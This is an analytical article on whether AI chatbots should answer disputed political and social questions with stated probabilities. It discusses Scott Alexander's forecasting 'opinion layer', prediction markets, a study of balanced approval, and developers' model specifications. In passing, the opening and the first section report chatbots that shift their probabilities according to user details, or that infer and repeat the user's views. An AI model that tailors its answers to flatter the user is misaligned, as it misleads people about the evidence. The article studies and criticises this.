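A developer who finds a large spread could have the model settle on a probability before it sees anything about the user, and use the user's details only to explain the answer. The developer could also have the model consider the claim and its denial together. In Andrews and Sarkar's main test model, asking about all 14 related events at once removed nearly all the incoherence. But a model can also make two probabilities add up to 100% by subtracting the first from 100%, so the developer should check that the answer stays the same when the denial comes first.

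## The proposal that AI answer disputed questions with forecasts

Even if a chatbot gave every user the same probability, people would need a reason to trust it on questions that nobody can check. Scott Alexander suggested one in July 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that AI companies try to keep chatbots from having opinions, so a chatbot asked for one will decline or, at worst, work out what the user thinks and repeat it. Alexander considers this neutrality mostly good, because nobody wants software that preaches at them, but he says it also stops chatbots from forming beliefs on the questions where better thinking could matter most. He proposes making forecasting the "opinion layer of AI". A chatbot would forecast what each choice would probably bring, without telling people how to vote.

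### From a forecasting record to an opinion

The proposal has four steps:

1. Researchers test forecasting methods on questions that resolve.
2. Someone certifies the most accurate method.
3. Chatbots apply that method to disputed questions as well.
4. The chatbot states the likely results of each option and leaves the choice to the user.

The first step already works, since the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. It is also cheap. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the US rate of colds would halve by 2040, it took five minutes and cost $8 to get an answer of 7%, with 212 sources cited. Another system, from the startup Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody will know whether they are right until 2040.

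The second step needs a certifier, and Alexander doesn't say who that would be. The record may not show a single best system either, because the top systems are too close to tell apart. Systems that forecast elections equally well could still give different answers about immigration.

The third step is the weakest. Alexander concedes there is less data on how forecasters handle questions that are long-term, society-wide or truly strange. His example is how mass immigration will affect Western society over many decades. He is sure an AI superforecaster would beat the average person on that question, but not sure it would beat the smart people a reader already trusts.

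Each kind of question could have its own certificate. The certificate for elections would be strong, and the one for policies similar to those tested in randomized trials would be weaker, based on how well models have predicted the results of such trials. No existing record would support a certificate for questions about the origin of a pandemic. A chatbot asked about the origin of COVID-19 could then add that its method has a good record on elections but no record on questions like this one.

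For the fourth step, Alexander imagines a voter choosing between J. D. Vance and Gavin Newsom. The chatbot describes the likely results of each presidency and discusses with the voter which is better. At most one of them will win that election, so at least half of these forecasts can never be checked. The chatbot also has to choose which results to describe. If it covers growth and unemployment but leaves out abortion and deportations, it steers the voter even if none of its numbers are false. Asking the voter which results matter to them would reduce this problem.

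His other example is someone who asks whether to marry their partner. The chatbot reads whatever texts and emails the person shares and might put the chance of divorce within five years at 85%. That forecast can be checked only if the couple marries. If most people who hear "85%" call off the wedding, the chatbot's accuracy will be measured only on the unusual couples who went ahead.

### The forecast Alexander rejected

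Alexander also asked the two AI systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander's own movement has put its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He kept hoping for one, and decided that this wasn't the kind of question AI superforecasters are good at. He added that AI experts have previously beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. But he admitted it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.

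Alexander's reason for rejecting the forecast may be correct, but a partisan could use the same reason to reject an unwelcome forecast on almost any disputed question. Users can guard against this by deciding whether a question suits the system before they see its answer. Alexander also could have accepted the forecast and still supported the treaty. A 1% chance can be worth pursuing if the treaty would be valuable enough and the campaign makes it noticeably more likely.

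Even with questions that resolve, finding out which system was better at forecasting rare events would take a long time. If the right probability for such questions were 1%, about 700 would have to resolve before the evidence typically favored 1% over 2.2% by 20 to 1.

### Letting markets settle disagreements

Alexander expects AI forecasters to disagree sometimes. A company might be biased, a government might force a bias on its country's models, or a model might pick up a bias from its training text. He proposes settling these disagreements with prediction markets. People could trust whichever AI system wins the others' money, or ignore the individual systems and use the market price. Because AI labor is cheap, hundreds of agents could bet on every question, including questions that ordinary users submit.

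Prediction markets would work for next year's unemployment rate. But Alexander's example of a disagreement is whether Vance would be a great president, which no market can settle. He recognizes this problem elsewhere in the essay, recommending that people ask an AI system directly about causes and effects because no contract can capture them. Markets would therefore help least with many of the disagreements that the opinion layer is meant to address.

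He also expects the swarm of agents to reduce the error to "the theoretical minimum". But if most of the agents run on the same few models, they will share many errors, and the price will reflect them.

Making money on prediction markets doesn't prove good judgment on every subject. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That shows skill at finding mispriced bets, which may have little to do with judging immigration policy.

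### The case for stating a number

A stated probability makes a chatbot's developer accountable. If the chatbot puts the chance of a laboratory leak at 25%, anyone can save the answer, compare it with the next version's, and ask what evidence justified any change. The answer "some evidence supports a leak" can't be checked this way, because it would be true whether the probability was 5% or 95%.

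Numbers also let readers compare chatbots. If three chatbots' answers about the same claim were "plausible", "possible" and "hard to rule out", readers couldn't tell whether the answers conflicted. Answers of 20%, 40% and 60% would make the conflict obvious, and reporters could look into it.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) explains the problem with a chatbot that never changes anyone's political views, which some people would prefer. Developers could train a model to have no effect on how people intend to vote, but such a model would resist every change of mind, including justified ones, and might hide important facts or even lie. Stray discusses an experiment from early 2024 in which talking with AI models moved people towards voting for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. He doesn't treat the shift as proof of bias, because it matters whether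 good arguments or manipulation caused it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot isn't neutral if it leaves a reader 90% confident in a claim when the evidence supports only 25%.

### The case against

Alexander thinks people who call "11%" fake when they hear it from a human forecaster will "eat it up" from an AI system, because science fiction has taught them to expect machines to talk that way. He counts this as an advantage, but it is a serious danger on questions outside the system's record. Readers who trusted a chatbot because of its record on elections would also trust its guesses about immigration, and most wouldn't notice that the record didn't cover immigration.

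A widely used chatbot would also spread the same mistakes to all its users. Suppose 1,001 voters each judge a claim independently and are right 60% of the time. The majority will almost always be right, because individual mistakes cancel out. If they all instead follow a chatbot that is right 75% of the time, each voter is right more often, but the majority is right only 75% of the time. Real voters already share some mistakes because they share news sources, so the actual loss of accuracy would be smaller.

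Companies will also face pressure to change particular numbers. Alexander writes that customers react to the slightest sign of partisan bias in technology products, and that a few well-publicized mishaps at Google and xAI pushed the industry towards neutrality. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. Because a percentage is exact, an official can demand that 25% become 40%. It is also harder for a company to change an exact number unnoticed, but only if outsiders keep records or the company publishes every change with its reasons.

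Harford has a different worry, that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. He is uneasy about the world's most powerful companies having very accurate forecasting systems. Even an honest forecast can change what happens. Suppose the AI treaty has a 1% chance if its supporters give up and a 5% chance if they persist. A forecast of 1% would be correct if it made them give up, and a forecast of 5% would be correct if it kept them going. A scoring rule therefore can't determine which one the developer should publish.

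Harford also thinks people lose something when they receive a forecast without working on it, much as a student learns little from an essay that a language model wrote. A planning exercise is useful partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. This is a good reason for a government not to hand its planning to a chatbot, but a weaker objection when the user would otherwise have done no research. A chatbot could preserve some of the benefit by first asking for the user's own estimate.

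### Equal approval from both sides

Stray's proposed standard, maximum equal approval, offers a way to measure offence. Under this standard, the best answer on a controversial topic is the one that as many people as possible on each side consider fair to their view, with equal approval from both sides.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the standard with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. Participants rated AI answers without knowing which model had written them. Some answers were a model's default response. GPT-5.4 also wrote one-sided answers and balanced answers, which had a short paragraph for each side. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

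| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Both sides liked Grok's default answers almost equally, but both preferred the balanced answers. On average, each side's approval of the balanced answers was only 0.06 lower than its approval of answers written for it. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval dropped by 26% because they objected to seeing the other side's case at all. Some participants also found it dehumanizing when an answer applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral problem. The opinion layer could provoke the same complaint, because it answers questions about what to do by listing consequences.

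Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left factual disputes to later work. Their standard could reward exaggeration if it were applied directly to a probability. Suppose one camp thinks a policy has an 80% chance of working, the other thinks 20%, and each approves less of an answer the further it is from the camp's own estimate. The chatbot must then answer 50% to get equal approval, whatever the evidence shows. If the first camp's leaders convince their members that the policy is certain to work, the answer rises to 60%.

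A developer could avoid this by using the evidence to set the probability and equal approval from both camps to test the explanation around it. Both camps might agree that an answer describes their best arguments fairly even when they dislike its conclusion. The study provides some support for this, since ratings of fairness fell by 2% or less when people saw a balanced answer instead of one written for their side. But the study didn't test answers that state probabilities, so the idea needs its own experiment.

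### What the developers' rules ask

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the spec's values include honesty, which covers being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. A model can do that by answering "probably" or "70%", so this value alone doesn't require or forbid a number.

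The Spec ranks its instructions by how easily users can override them. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in the February 2025 version, ranked below "Assume an objective point of view". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that guidelines are still weak defaults. If "Express uncertainty" is still a guideline, a user could probably get a percentage by asking for one, but could also ask for an answer with no caveats.

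The new Spec also warns that a model undermines human agency if it decides for itself what society should choose. That fits Alexander's plan to have AI forecast results and let voters decide how to vote. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for questions like "Why is crime rising?", where people dispute whether crime is rising at all.

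Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its model, Claude. Mowshowitz describes the constitution as relying more on character and virtue than on rules. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and generally not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Claude could convey its confidence accurately with a percentage or a well-chosen word.

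### Five answers to one question

Suppose a user asks, "Would raising the minimum wage cost jobs?" The answers below use the Congressional Budget Office's distribution and the two research reviews by economists on opposite sides of the dispute.

| Format | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bare percentage | "There is an 83% chance that it would." |
| Range with reasons | "Probably some. If low-wage workers' pay rose by 10%, their employment would probably fall by around 2.5% within a year. There is about a one-in-six chance of no fall, and a similar chance of a fall above 7.5%. Most of the evidence comes from modest increases, so a very large one is harder to predict." |
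| Attributed estimates | "For a 10% rise in low-wage workers' pay, the Congressional Budget Office's middle estimate is 2.5% fewer jobs. Arindrajit Dube's review implies 1.7%, and David Neumark and Peter Shirley's implies 2.2%." |
| Number on request | "Probably some, but a small share of low-wage jobs. I can give you figures if you want them." |
| No number | "Economists disagree. Some studies find job losses, and others find little or no effect." |

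The bare percentage is the easiest to compare across chatbots, but it leaves out how many jobs are at stake.

Attributing a figure to economists protects the developer, because anyone who dislikes the figure can dispute it with them. Attribution would help readers less on the origin of COVID-19, where they would get 25% from Good Judgment's superforecasters and 94% from Rootclaim, with no way to choose between them. The chatbot also has to choose whom to quote, and adding an advocacy group's figure could completely change a reader's impression.

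Giving a probability only on request spares people who don't want one, but the chatbot should still make its estimate before it knows anything about the user.

The range with reasons is the best default for this question. It gives the size of the effect and shows where the evidence is limited, and a critic can challenge each part separately. Naming the Congressional Budget Office as the source would improve it. It is also the longest answer, and some readers will remember only "probably some", which is correct but less informative.

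The answer with no number resembles the balanced answers that people liked in Stray and colleagues' study. That format suits the question of whether the government should raise the minimum wage, which is partly about values. When the question is whether an increase would eliminate jobs, the format leaves out most of what economists know.
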